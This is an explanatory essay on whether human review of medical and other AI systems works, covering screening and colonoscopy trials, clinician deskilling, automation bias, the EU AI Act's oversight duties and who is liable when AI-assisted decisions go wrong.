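Sánchez suggests that people use AI best when they can check its output with little effort. A radiologist can look at a spot that a system has marked on a scan, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis may take nearly as much reasoning as making one. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which randomised 105,934 women. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and did 44% less reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. Less human checking therefore gave results at least as good on these measures, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

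### Loss of skill

Even a reviewer who is good at catching errors may get worse if AI does most of the work. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined what happened to 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths, looking only at procedures the doctors performed without the AI.

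In the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 such procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after statistical adjustment for other measured factors.

But nobody had randomly assigned doctors or patients, so something else may have changed at the same time. Sánchez lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients. If the centres tended to use AI for patients at higher risk, for example, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The study also covered only one country and a few months, so it can't show whether the effect lasts. A randomised trial, or regular tests of the same doctors without AI, could tell these explanations apart.

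The loss of skill also has to be weighed against the tool's benefit. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of those examined with AI and 40.4% of those examined without it. A patient may therefore be better off with a less skilled doctor who has AI than with a more skilled one who does not. The lost skill matters when the system is unavailable or misses something.

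The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues more generally that as a system improves, people give it more work and get less practice at the judgement they need to oversee it. The article recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. The argument is plausible, but it weakens the claim that people will always be a safeguard, because it implies that their ability to oversee AI declines unless they keep practising.

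### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act nevertheless requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and tools for screening job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

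Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires the developer to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of it. The World Economic Forum piece describes this less precisely, as a duty on overseers to stay alert to the bias. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An on-screen warning about automation bias might satisfy part of Article 14, but the trial of doctors who had taken a 20-hour course suggests that awareness alone won't prevent the bias.

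These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, including most medical devices that use AI, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The EU's data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Regulators have said that a token review does not exempt a decision from this rule, according to the World Economic Forum article. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and enough knowledge to assess the relevant data.

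### Whether oversight rules protect people

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and found that they gave people oversight tasks that the available evidence suggests they cannot perform well. The policies make faulty tools seem acceptable, because officials can say that a person is overseeing them. They also let agencies and suppliers shift the blame for a bad tool to the worker who failed to correct it.

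A medical example supports his concern. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers compared its warnings with patients' outcomes across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could ignore any alert, but they saw one patient at a time and could not easily tell how the model performed overall.

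A commercial program used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program recommended too few Black patients for extra care. A nurse approving its recommendations one by one would have had little chance of noticing the disparity.

The best reply to Green is that properly designed and tested oversight can work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing the average accuracy rating from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher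 than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, although the traffic light was itself an automatic check. The researchers had also planted the errors, which models may spot more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. Having the system explain its reasoning is another popular remedy, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that it does not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice.

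Green would accept human oversight if, before adopting a tool, agencies showed that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review the evidence. Sánchez similarly proposes studying how often doctors override AI and testing their skills without it. But few overrides may mean that doctors aren't thinking or that the system is right, so the count is useful only alongside the outcomes. An employer could insert known errors into the work and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch almost none, or reject more good advice than bad, requiring their approval makes the results worse.

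### Catching errors and taking responsibility

Evidence can show that human review isn't needed to catch an AI system's errors. A trial published in 2018 tested a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. Among 900 people with diabetes, it correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets agreed with the American regulator. For a task like this, regulators can decide whether a person needs to review each image by testing whether the review improves the results.

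Responsibility is a separate reason for human oversight. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis may want an explanation, an apology or compensation, and a professional body may need to stop the person responsible from practising. A model can produce the words of an apology, but it has no money to pay compensation and no licence to lose. Greater accuracy would not change this, just as a lawyer stays responsible for a brief that a program has checked.

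A person can be responsible for a result without checking it personally. The head of a hospital laboratory can answer for thousands of blood tests without repeating any of them. Her job is to choose a reliable machine, have staff test it regularly and act when something goes wrong. The need for responsibility is therefore a reason to have an identifiable person or organisation answer for an AI system, but it does not by itself require a person to read every output. When there is too much output for people to review carefully, this may be the only realistic form of responsibility.

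Responsibility without control can also be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A doctor who has 30 seconds to approve each AI diagnosis could be in that position. Sánchez notes that a doctor could be liable for following wrong advice or for rejecting advice that turns out to be right.

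The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol that Sánchez cites. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a system's recommendation. Legislators could place more of the liability on hospitals or developers, who have more control over which system a doctor uses and how well it works. Trials can show who is best at preventing mistakes, but legislators and courts must decide who is liable for those that still happen.
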